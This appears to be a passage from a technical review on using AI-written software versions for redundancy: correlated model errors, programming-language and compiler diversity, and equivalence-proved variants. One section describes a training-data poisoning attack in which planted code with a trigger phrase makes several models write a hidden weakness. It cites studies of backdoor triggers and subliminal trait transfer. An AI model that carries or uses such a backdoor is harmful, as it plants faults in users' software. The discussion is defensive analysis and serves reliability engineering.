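In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 156 Verilog problems to 17 models, with ten attempts each. The best single model solved 148 problems, and the other sixteen added only two more. The researchers nonetheless concluded that combining models could nearly eliminate functional failures. The same types of circuit were hard for every family, especially those that must remember earlier inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 72% of its attempts at one such type and 100% of its attempts at arithmetic circuits. In Eckhardt and Lee's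 model, this uneven difficulty is a source of coincident failures.

One of the six problems that no model solved asks for eight flip-flops, each storing one bit, which is about as simple as a memory circuit can be. All 170 attempts at it failed, so the fault may well lie in the task's wording or its test. If the test's expected output is wrong, every correct version appears to fail on the same input, so failures shared by all versions are worth checking by hand before attributing them to the models.

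Some differences between model families do not provide usable diversity. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Karri and colleagues, 2026) examined 195 designs that could not be turned into physical circuits. Open models more often left out a required outer module or used constructs with no hardware equivalent, while proprietary models failed later in the conversion. The conversion tool rejects all such designs, so none could run as a version.

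### Newer models

The hardware studies also show how old the twelve models in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment are. GPT-OSS 120B, the best of the twelve, passed 69% of its attempts in Liu and colleagues' test, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On Fu and colleagues' 100-point scale for circuit quality, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 59 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40, while Gemini 3 Pro led with 85. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro date from around the beginning of 2026. By December the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so even the best of the twelve are more than one generation behind.

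It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Among the twelve models, stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, and if that trend continues, mixing today's models should work better than the effectiveness of 0.44 suggests. But the wrong circle appeared in versions from four of Ron and colleagues' five harnesses, which used considerably newer models, and the five models that invented the same 104 package names were in use in April 2026. Repeating the experiment with current models would require harder problems, because the present ones were chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for six older models.

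## Why model families share errors, and how to choose models that share fewer

Two AI companies can keep their engineers apart and still produce similar models, because much of what shapes a model comes from outside the company. Models from different developers can have these things in common:

- **Training text.** Developers collect much of it from the same public websites and code repositories, so a mistake that many people have copied can reach all their models.
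- **Each other's outputs.** In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on answers that another model wrote. AI-written text on the web can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.
- **A base model.** Many published models are modified copies of a few open ones, such as Llama and Qwen.
- **Post-training.** After the first stage of training, developers use similar methods to teach models to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

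The clearest measurements concern models that share a base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two Llama models, one of which can also read images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. One would expect this if Meta built the image-reading model on a related text-only one.

The evidence on post-training is indirect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. It also found that switching to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

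Shared text and distillation may cause models to share errors, but this is still conjecture. Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest both causes only as an intuition in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Testing this properly would require training several models in the same way on different data and comparing their failures, which none of these studies did.

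Shared errors don't prove shared training. Knight and Leveson's students made coinciding mistakes even though they hadn't learned from a web corpus, and Ron and colleagues trace many of the coding agents' coincident failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorised solutions can't be the main cause in their experiment, because they analysed only programs that failed a test, and a memorised solution would normally be correct. Their argument doesn't rule out bad habits that the models learned from the same code.

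### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and four options per question. They also selected 349 of the 2,041 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard of open models, where most questions had ten options. Including a smaller test on rating job applicants, the study covered over 350 models.

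When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picking. The HuggingFace result is stronger because it is over three times the random level, while the Helm result is about twice. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random picking predicts.

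A regression separated the effects of company and architecture on this agreement. On HuggingFace, a typical pair of models with different companies and architectures agreed on 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 8. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points. Choosing models that differ in both therefore helps, but most of the agreement above chance remains. Some of it may come from a common origin that the labels don't show. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

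In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, an earlier study of 37 models, Bradley (2024) found that every pair shared more wrong answers than random picking would produce. Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most Llama models another. But Llama 3 70B Instruct was unlike all the other models, including its base model. Model family therefore allows a useful first guess about whether two models share errors, but it can't replace measuring those errors.

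Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 64.4%. If they actually agree on 78% of questions, CAPA is (0.78 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.38. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its first choice.

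The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Comparing only models from different developers removes the effect of a company reusing its own model, but not the effect of one company training on another's outputs.

Similarity also matters when a maker uses an AI model to check the versions. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A checker that resembles the generator may therefore accept the generator's mistakes.

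### Do stronger models share more errors or fewer?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models share more errors. But Nogueira et al. found that programs written by stronger models share fewer failures with programs written by other models. These findings conflict partly because the studies counted different things.

Tieman and Markou split shared error into two parts. *Joint failure*, J, is how often both models are wrong when at least one is. *Error agreement*, E, is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Multiplying them gives the chance that both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong:

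same wrong answer = J × E

Kim and colleagues' main measure, E, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An E of 60% doesn't mean that a second model has a 60% chance of failing when the first does. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests each program failed, not what it output, so their measure concerns joint failure. A 1-out-of-2 system also depends on joint failure, whether or not the wrong answers match.

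Kim and colleagues also published regressions for J × E, so dividing those figures by E gives a rough estimate of J. The table gives these estimates for pairs of models from different companies and, on HuggingFace, with different architectures. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy.

| Leaderboard | Pair | E | J × E | J, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
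| Helm | Both strong | 74% | 32% | 43% |
| Helm | One strong, one weak | 58% | 20% | 36% |
| Helm | Both weak | 52% | 23% | 45% |
| HuggingFace | Both strong | 45% | 26% | 58% |
| HuggingFace | One strong, one weak | 38% | 22% | 57% |
| HuggingFace | Both weak | 39% | 26% | 66% |

Strong pairs have the highest error agreement but not the highest joint failure. On these estimates, the main difference is that strong models more often choose the same wrong answer when both fail. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because strong models make fewer errors and would overlap less by chance. Nogueira and colleagues' score measures overlap above the independence baseline, so strong pairs could still score higher with a J about the same as that of weak pairs.

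The choice of pairs also matters. Strong models were a minority of Nogueira and colleagues' twelve, so they were mostly paired with weaker ones. In the table, mixed pairs have the lowest J × E on both leaderboards. Nogueira and colleagues also report that pairs of strong models got only a moderate share of the possible gain from voting, so two strong models may differ less than a strong and a weak one.

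The difference in tasks probably also contributes to the opposite results. Weak models that guess on a multiple-choice test spread their errors over the options, while stronger models may rule out the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one. In programming, many weak models make the same simple mistake, such as using a method that is too slow, and stronger models avoid it.

Faulty questions could also create the trend on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over ten-option questions, but the answer key is wrong for 1% of the questions. If each model knows half the answers, they agree on 12% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 90%, they agree on 47%, because about half of their shared "errors" are then correct answers that the key marks wrong.

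There is some evidence of this problem. Among more than 12,000 questions, Bradley found seven on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Nobody has worked out how much of the trend such questions explain. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for difficulty.

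Researchers could settle this question by giving strong and weak models the same coding problems, recording the wrong outputs as well as the failed tests, and reporting J and E separately for strong, weak and mixed pairs. The problems would have to be hard enough that strong models often fail, and someone would have to check by hand the tests that every model fails.

### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

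The most direct way to choose models is to run their programs on the maker's own tests and compare the failure vectors. This works poorly when the programs rarely fail, because there are too few failures to compare. In September 2026 Tieman and Markou proposed a measure that needs no failures. It compares how two models write when answering ordinary chat prompts, on the theory that models that write similarly will also make similar mistakes.

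They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 answers in all. Then they paired up the answers that two models gave to the same prompt and calculated the *normalised compression distance*:

distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is texts x and y joined together. Compression programs save space by exploiting patterns, so if y repeats patterns from x, xy compresses to little more than the size of one text alone. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and xy to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If xy compressed to only 520 bytes, the distance would be 0.24.

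This distance also depends on the answers' length and characters, which reveal little about how a model works. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys the order. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to predict the real distance between two models from the shuffled distance. The pair's *diversity score* is the real distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the two models' answers differ more in order and structure than their length and characters would predict.

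The shuffled control was essential. Among equally capable pairs, those with a larger raw compression distance tended to share slightly more wrong answers (correlation +0.10), while those with a higher diversity score tended to share fewer (−0.15).

The researchers tested the score on ten benchmarks of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, such as GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition mathematics). Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated J × E and corrected it for chance, using the other 36 models' answers to estimate how likely a model was to give each wrong answer.

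With capability and difference in meaning held constant, the average correlation between the diversity score and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The effect is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. It appeared in both joint failure and error agreement, so it isn't limited to models choosing the same wrong option.

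Tieman and Markou measured how much answers differed in meaning with an *embedding model*, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Once they held the diversity score constant, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers, and with the main embedding model such pairs shared more (+0.160).

But the comparison depends on the embedding model. With two stronger models, the correlation for the diversity score shrank from −0.216 to −0.128 and −0.106. Difference in meaning still added no benefit of its own, but the two measures overlap so much that they are hard to separate. A version of the score that removes each model's general tendencies gave larger correlations, between −0.25 and −0.28, and did not weaken with the stronger embeddings.

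### Using the score to choose a voting group

Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models for diversity and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of about the same accuracy. A group answered a question only if at least three of its members gave the same answer.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Equally capable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
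| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where the diverse groups also gave fewer correct answers and left more questions unanswered. Without that benchmark, the diverse groups still averaged 8.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 8.9. Choosing groups by difference in meaning removed only 0.3 to 0.5 wrong answers per 100, depending on the embedding model.

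When the rule required four matching answers out of five, the diverse groups again gave fewer wrong answers, but only because they answered fewer questions. A safety engineer might still accept fewer answers if the system can stop safely whenever its versions disagree.

None of this was tested on code. The prompts were ordinary chat requests, and the benchmarks had short answers that are easy to compare, whereas a program can fail in different ways on thousands of inputs. The results also come from comparisons with equally capable groups, not with the best single model, which beat every combination in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment.

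The score is therefore most useful for making a shortlist. A maker could first exclude models with a known common base, then prefer high-scoring pairs among the models that are good enough, and then run their programs on the same demanding tests. Tieman and Markou also tried PhyloLM, a tool that uses the first few characters of models' replies to infer how the models are related. On the 30 models they could test, it didn't predict shared wrong answers once they took the diversity score into account. They could run it only through chat services, for which it is less well suited, so the result is weak evidence about the value of knowing a model's real ancestry.

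### Faults planted through training data

Shared training data could also carry deliberate faults. An attacker might publish code with a hidden weakness, hoping that several developers will train on it and that all their models will learn to write the weakness when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. If the maker gives every generator the same specification containing that phrase, all the versions could have the weakness. Ordinary tests might not reveal it, just as they can miss a backdoor that a compiler inserts.

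The first step of such an attack looks feasible. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes on text that included planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even when the model was large and trained on far more clean text. But gibberish is much easier to notice than a subtle programming fault, and the experiment did not test whether the same documents would affect different companies' models. Each company filters its data and trains its models differently, so a planted fault might survive in one family and disappear in another.

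A model can also pass on traits through text that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had the same base. Using models with different bases should therefore block this route, but it doesn't protect against planted code that every developer collects from the web.

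## Writing the versions in different programming languages

After the model, the programming language is the most obvious thing to vary between versions. The maker can have an AI model write the same program in C or Python by changing one word in the prompt. Three experiments from 2026 produced different results on how much this helps. In one, pairs of C++ and Java programs apparently failed together less than half as often as they would if their failures were independent. In another, faulty versions in different languages mostly failed on the same inputs. Much of the difference in results comes from how the researchers measured the effect.

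### What a change of language can remove

Writing versions in different languages can protect against a shared mistake, but only if the languages handle that mistake differently. In the contest problem Factovisors, for example, a program must determine whether a number m divides n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The obvious method is to calculate n! and try the division, but 13! is 6,227,020,800, which is too large for a 32-bit integer. In C it typically wraps round to 1,932,053,504, which is not divisible by 13, so the program wrongly outputs that 13 does not divide 13!. Python's integers grow as needed, so the same method gives the right answer. Java's standard integer also has 32 bits and wraps round in the same way, so a C version and a Java version would fail together.

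Memory errors are similar. Some of the programs in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment crashed because of very large local arrays, which C and C++ put on the stack, a small area of memory. Java and Python keep them in a much larger area, so the same design probably wouldn't crash in those languages.

Library functions can also differ. Python's `round` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while C's `round` turns it into 3. If the specification requires halves to be rounded up, only the C version is right.

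Writing the versions in different languages doesn't prevent errors that come from misreading a requirement. In the "3n+1" contest problem, a number is halved if it is even, or multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must find the longest such sequence among all starting points between them, and i may be larger than j. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found that 26% of human-written programs didn't swap the numbers when i was larger, and so returned 0. AI models make this mistake too. Almeida and colleagues found that 3,725 of their 5,000 test inputs were hard both for people and for the open models they ran, which is exactly the number of inputs in which i is larger than j.

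Changing the programming language also doesn't remove a wrong formula, since the formula means the same thing in every language. The wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust.

### Languages and human programmers

The best-known experiment on language diversity is a 1988 flight control study by Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz, which used six versions, each in a different language. According to Bishop, only two of the 93 faults appeared in more than one version. Both came from the specification. One was due to illegible text, and the other occurred because a team did not act on a correction.

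The study had no comparison group of versions in a single language. The closest substitute is a later flight control experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which had twelve versions, all in one language, written under similar rules and tested more thoroughly. Again only two faults were shared, each by two versions. Strict development and testing therefore seem to explain the low numbers better than the languages do. In an earlier German experiment, three teams wrote a reactor protection program in three languages, and two versions still shared a fault in ten cases. Bishop concludes that the choice of language has little to do with common faults, although programs in strictly structured languages such as Ada had fewer faults overall.

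Contest websites later provided much larger samples. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, used C, C++ and Pascal programs written for three problems on the UVa Online Judge, a site where anyone can submit solutions. They took each programmer's first submission. To imitate testing, they removed the least reliable programs from each language's pool until its average PFD reached a chosen value. Then they compared pairs drawn from pools with the same average.

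When the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) was above about 3%, programs failed almost independently and the language made no difference. Below 1%, pairs of a Pascal program with a C or C++ program usually did better than pairs of C with C++. On the 3n+1 problem, this was because Pascal programmers hardly ever get the loop `for i := m to n` wrong, while C and C++ programmers make many different mistakes in `for (i=m; i<=n; i++)`.

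On Factovisors, the advantage of the mixed pairs grew towards infinity as the average PFD fell. Van der Meulen and Revilla warned that their filtering might have caused this. By then each pool contained only a few kinds of faulty program, and the last ones in the Pascal pool happened to fail on different inputs from the last ones in the C and C++ pools. Even before the filtering, only 20 of the 71 Pascal programs were partly faulty.

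In a larger study, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 89,402 programs for 60 problems. They confirmed the benefit but concluded that the effectiveness of language diversity "appears to be low". In his thesis, van der Meulen estimates the reduction from a second version at about a hundredfold for reliable programs, with only a modest extra gain from a second language. The languages compared, C, C++ and Pascal, are fairly similar, so languages that differ more might do better.

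### Four languages and fourteen models

In July 2026 Almeida and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with AI-written programs. They used 3n+1, Factovisors and a third contest problem, Factors and Factorials, where the task is to factor N! into primes. Fourteen models, five commercial and nine open, wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers gave each model the original task text, requested 24,800 programs per problem, and discarded those that failed every test. They filtered the pools as van der Meulen and Revilla had and looked at 1-out-of-2 pairs.

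The table gives the reliability improvement ratio R (the PFD of a single version divided by that of a pair) next to the value R would have if the two versions failed independently.

| Problem | Languages | Average PFD | R, AI pairs | R, human pairs | R if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | C++ and Java | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44,378 | 193 | 20,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | C and Java | 10⁻⁴ | 1,362 | too few programs | 10,000 |
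| Factors and Factorials | C and C++ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | too few programs | 282 | 20,000 |
| Factovisors | C++ and Java | 10⁻⁴ | 349 | 817 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | C++ and Java | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,151 | too few programs | 2,000,000 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where an R of 44,378 means that both versions in a pair fail together about 1.1 times in a billion, compared with 2.5 for independent versions. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this requires a negative covariance, meaning that inputs that are hard in C++ tend to be easy in Java. Almeida and colleagues describe such language pairs as moving towards the independence bound, but the ratio in this row is more than twice that bound.

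The R of 44,378 rests on very few failures, though. With 5,000 tests, an average PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is 0.25 failed tests per program, so at least three quarters of the programs in each pool must be perfect. There were 3,848 perfect C++ programs and 3,636 perfect Java programs. Even if a quarter of each pool was faulty, there would be about 25 million possible pairs, and that R would mean only about 140 shared failures among them. Twelve C++ programs and twelve Java programs that failed the same single test would produce 144 shared failures.

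AI models may make one common mistake less often than humans do, which could also explain most of the gap between AI and human pairs. Van der Meulen found that 1.7% of human programs gave the wrong answer for the starting number 1. They applied the rule before checking whether the sequence had already ended, so they counted 1, 4, 2, 1 and returned 4 instead of 1. This mistake affects only three of Almeida and colleagues' tests, so the filtering would remove such programs late. If 1.7% of both human pools had this fault, R could not exceed about 290, however different their other faults were.

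### Ratios that reflect the number of perfect programs

Some of Almeida and colleagues' other ratios barely measure diversity at all, because R can be high simply when nearly every program is perfect. If a pool has only one faulty program, a pair fails only when the calculation draws that program twice, so R equals the size of the pool. The published figures match this closely:

| Pool | Perfect programs | R at the lowest PFD compared |
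|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, AI, C++ | 3,848 | 3,850 |
| Factors and Factorials, AI, all languages | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, AI, C | 383 | 384 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, all languages | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C | 896 | 897 |

Almeida and colleagues interpret the higher human ratios on Factors and Factorials as superior diversity, but the human pools just contained more programs that were perfect. They do warn that ratios at these extremes should be interpreted with caution, because a single kind of fault can dominate a depleted pool.

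A pair from two languages can't contain the same program twice, but the size of the pool still matters:

R = F × N / S

F is the total number of test failures in the first pool, N is the number of programs in the second, and S is the number of shared failures. Three failures in the C pool, 454 Java programs (451 perfect and three faulty) and one shared failure would give exactly the 1,362 for C and Java. This reconstruction may be wrong, but an average PFD of 10⁻⁴ on 99 tests allows only about four failures in either pool.

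If it is right, the filtering also doesn't produce exactly the target average PFD of 10⁻⁴, since the two pools would average about 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵. A larger difference from the target could explain the result above the level predicted by independence. If the Java pool for 3n+1 had an average PFD of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, independence would predict an R of about 44,378.

### Pascal

Pascal was the most useful partner language for human programmers, but AI models wrote it badly. On the 3n+1 problem, 66% of the Pascal programs failed to compile or failed every test, compared with 15% of the programs in the other three languages. Even the commercial models failed this way in 50% of their Pascal programs and under 1% of the others. People's first valid programs were about as good in Pascal as in C, and just under half were perfect in each language. Almeida and colleagues think the models probably saw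 too few examples of Pascal during training.

A program that doesn't compile is easy to reject, so the low yield mostly requires extra attempts. The bigger problem is that few of the remaining programs were very reliable. The comparison needs pools with the same average PFD, and at low PFDs there was often no Pascal pool. Almeida and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about Pascal, the language that had looked most promising.

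Current coding agents can compile and repair their own programs, which should help with less common languages. Shape of Code mentions another 2026 study in which AI models wrote 34 chess engines in 17 languages. But Pascal still had the lowest acceptance rate in Ron and colleagues' experiment, with 13 of 23 attempts accepted, compared with 18 for Python and 17 for Rust.

### Five languages and majority voting

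Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit from mixing languages. Majority voting among three programs achieved 0.37 of the gain that independent failures would allow when all three were in one language, and 0.44 when the group included at least two languages. The figures for five programs were the same. Mixing models raised this share by more than twice as much as mixing languages did.

The difference of 0.07 is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it has little practical effect. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, so voting could add at most 12 percentage points, and 0.07 of that is less than one point. Voting among three programs had a reliability of 0.90 whether or not the languages were mixed.

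The combination of languages also matters a little. The correlation φ between failures, converted from their overlap, was about 0.78 for two Python programs and 0.63 for a Python program and a Java program. It was 0.70 for C with C++ and 0.69 for C++ with Rust. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Python programs rely more on ready-made libraries, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong and so concentrates the errors. Pairing a Python program with one in a compiled language is probably better than pairing it with a second Python program, but most of the correlation remains.

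### Why the experiments disagree

The results may differ because Almeida and colleagues studied 1-out-of-2 pairs, while Nogueira and colleagues studied majority votes. This difference in architecture explains why the numbers are on different scales, but it doesn't show whether a second language helps. Ron and colleagues also reported results for pairs, and their mixed-language pairs failed together about as often as same-language pairs.

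The type of problem matters more. Almeida and colleagues' ratio exceeds the independence bound on 3n+1 but is far below it on the other two problems. On Factovisors, at a PFD of 10⁻⁴, people's mixed-language pairs did better than the AI ones. On Factors and Factorials, only 11% to 14% of the commercial models' valid programs were perfect in each language. The researchers suspect that the models missed an exact output format, which another language would not fix. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, had found in programs written by people that the gain from forcing differences varied greatly between problems and methods. Some combinations did much better than uncontrolled diversity, but no simple rule predicted which.

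The 3n+1 tests also don't exercise integer overflow, one of the faults that a second language is best placed to remove. They use starting numbers up to 100, and no sequence from these goes above 9,232, which fits in a 16-bit integer. Overflow in the sequence itself therefore doesn't explain why the C++ and Java programs differed on this problem.

Time limits can make languages look more different than they are. Almeida and colleagues stopped any program that took longer than 0.2 seconds on a test, with an allowance for Java's slow start, so a slow method may pass in C++ and fail in Java. But the slower version will usually fail on every input where the faster one runs out of time, so the pair is no better than the faster version alone. Time limits probably had little effect on 3n+1, where the longest sequence in the tests has 119 numbers and any sensible program finishes almost instantly.

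The pools also mix models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the language. On 3n+1, the commercial models wrote only five partly faulty C++ programs but 118 partly faulty Java ones, so a C++ fault and a Java fault may differ because different models wrote the programs. Almeida and colleagues compare the 44,378 for C++ and Java with 4,790 for the pool of all AI programs, and conclude that changing the language gives a much larger gain than changing the model or temperature within one language. But that pool contains all four languages, and about 70% of random pairs from its perfect programs would already mix two languages. Mixing languages in general therefore can't account for the ninefold difference.

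The large share of perfect programs seems to be the main reason the two studies differ. Almeida and colleagues' highest ratios come from pools with very few failures, where one or two faults decide the result. Nogueira and colleagues calculated correlations only from programs that failed at least once, and their voting results cover 224 problems, so no single fault can dominate. Their smaller figure is the better guide to what a second language will usually add, and it agrees with the low effectiveness that van der Meulen and Revilla found for human programmers across 60 problems.

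A cleaner experiment would take programs from one model and compare pairs that mix C++ and Java with pairs written in the same language, over many problems. It would also need tests with large numbers and awkward inputs, so that language-dependent faults could appear.

### Translating one program or writing each version afresh

To get versions in several languages, the maker can give the generator the specification again for each language, as all three 2026 experiments did, or ask for one version and have a model translate it. Translation lets the maker check the new version against the old one, but a faithful translation keeps the original's algorithm, formulas and reading of the specification.

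*Galápagos* (2024), a tool by Ron, Baudry, Monperrus and two colleagues, uses the second approach. It has a language model write variants of an existing C program, some of them in other languages, and then proves that they are functionally equivalent to the original. This prevents a variant from introducing new mistakes, but it also guarantees that every variant repeats the original's wrong answers. If the original treats "between i and j" as if i were always smaller, so do all the variants. The tool is meant to protect against faults introduced after the source code is finished, such as compiler errors, and its variants can protect only against those.

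The two aims conflict when, for example, an integer overflows. If a model translates the C program for 13! into Python in the natural way, the Python version will give the right answer, so the proof of equivalence will fail. For the proof to succeed, the translation would have to imitate the C program's 32-bit arithmetic and repeat the wrong answer.

Writing each version from the specification at least allows a different interpretation or method, but a coding agent that finds the first version in its working folder may translate it without being asked. A maker who wants fresh versions should therefore keep earlier ones where the agent can't read them. Even then, the same model may choose the same solution in both languages, as seems to have happened with the wrong circle.

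The multi-language ensemble that Xue and colleagues proposed in 2024 was meant to make AI-written code more accurate, not to provide redundancy. Almeida and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own study. Such an ensemble can succeed if one language leads the model to a correct program. A redundant system also needs the other versions to fail on different inputs, which Xue and colleagues did not measure.

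## Different compilers and tools

Versions in different languages can still depend on the same tools. A C program and a Rust program may share no source code but still pass through the same compiler, call the same mathematics library and run on the same kind of processor. A fault in any of these can make both versions fail, even if their source code is correct.

### How a correct program becomes a faulty one

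A *miscompilation* occurs when a compiler produces machine code that behaves differently from the source code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a C function that checks whether a variable holding 1 is greater than one holding 255. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled the function into code that returned true, an error that reading the source code would not reveal.

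A compiler usually works in three stages. The *front end* translates a programming language into an *intermediate representation*, a simpler language used inside the compiler. The *middle end* rewrites the intermediate representation to make the program faster, and the *back end* turns the result into instructions for a particular processor. Only the front end must differ for each programming language, so compilers for several languages often share the rest. LLVM is a widely shared middle and back end. According to SemiAnalysis, Clang (a C and C++ compiler), rustc (the Rust compiler) and AMD's compiler for graphics chips all use it.

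*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes an LLVM fault that shows how this can matter. In a simplified version, a memory cell holds 5 and a loop adds 1 to it three times, so it should end at 8. The loop can also write to the cell through a pointer, p, but only if an error occurs, and none does.

1. To save time, LLVM copies the value that p points to, 5, into a register before the loop and plans to write it back afterwards.
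2. This is safe only if p and the counter use different cells. LLVM relies on a note in the code that they do, but the note holds only when the write through p actually happens.
3. The loop raises the cell to 8.
4. LLVM's final write puts the old 5 back.

Rust code often carries such notes, and C programmers can add them with the keyword `restrict`. A C version built with Clang and a Rust version could therefore both end at 5, and a voter would accept the wrong value. A version built with GCC would not go through this LLVM step.

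Tan and colleagues found more evidence that Rust programs inherit LLVM's faults. Eight of the 28 miscompilations they collected from the Rust project's bug tracker came from faults in LLVM. They also gave an AI agent 124 miscompilations from LLVM's own tracker, and it triggered 60 of them with ordinary Rust programs.

But existing programs rarely trigger these faults. Tan and colleagues built 13 Rust programs with and without the fix for each of 48 known faults. Of the 552 comparisons that worked, 447 produced identical files and nine produced files that differed only in layout. In the other 96, both versions gave the same outputs on every input tried, though no program was tested on more than 83 inputs. A second compiler therefore matters most when the source code is already very reliable. It would not have helped with the wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

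Compilers are not the only shared tools:

| Pair of versions | What they may still share |
|---|---|
| C and C++, both built with GCC | Everything after the front end |
| C built with Clang, and Rust | LLVM |
| C built with GCC, and C built with Clang | The C library and the processor |
| C and Python | The C mathematics library, and the compiler that built the Python interpreter |

A miscompiled library can cause errors in programs written in any language. Developers investigating a test failure in the mathematics library FLINT found a GCC fault and reproduced it in a few lines of code. Their report on GCC Bugzilla shows a program that should print 6, 4 and 1 but prints its starting values, 3, 2 and 1, when compiled with one optional loop setting. If someone built FLINT with that setting, any program that called the affected function could get wrong answers.

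### Rewriting a function with Galápagos

*Galápagos* tries to avoid miscompilations by changing the source code while keeping the compiler. A maker gives it a C function, called the *reference*, and it works in these steps:

1. A language model writes variants that should do the same thing, in C or Go.
2. The tool compiles each variant, first alone and then inside the original project, and runs the project's tests.
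3. A program called alive-tv tries to prove that the variant and the reference give the same result for every input. It compares them in LLVM's intermediate representation, which is why the languages can differ.
4. The tool combines the reference and the surviving variants into one function, which runs them all and stops the program unless every result agrees.

The test used 30 short functions from six open-source projects, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL. None called other functions or had side effects. GPT-4o wrote ten C variants and ten Go variants of each function.

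| Variants | C | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 300 | 300 |
| Compiled alone | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled inside the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |
| Distinct in LLVM's intermediate representation | 91 | 36 |
| Distinct as fully optimised machine code | 72 | 21 |

Only 170 of the 455 variants that passed the tests also passed the proof. Some of the others may have been correct, because alive-tv could not handle every LLVM instruction. But the proof also found real errors. One variant of a libsodium function passed the tests but returned about 7.2 billion for a pair of inputs where the reference returns about 13.4 trillion. Both values are consistent with the variant keeping only the lowest 32 bits of a multiplication's result.

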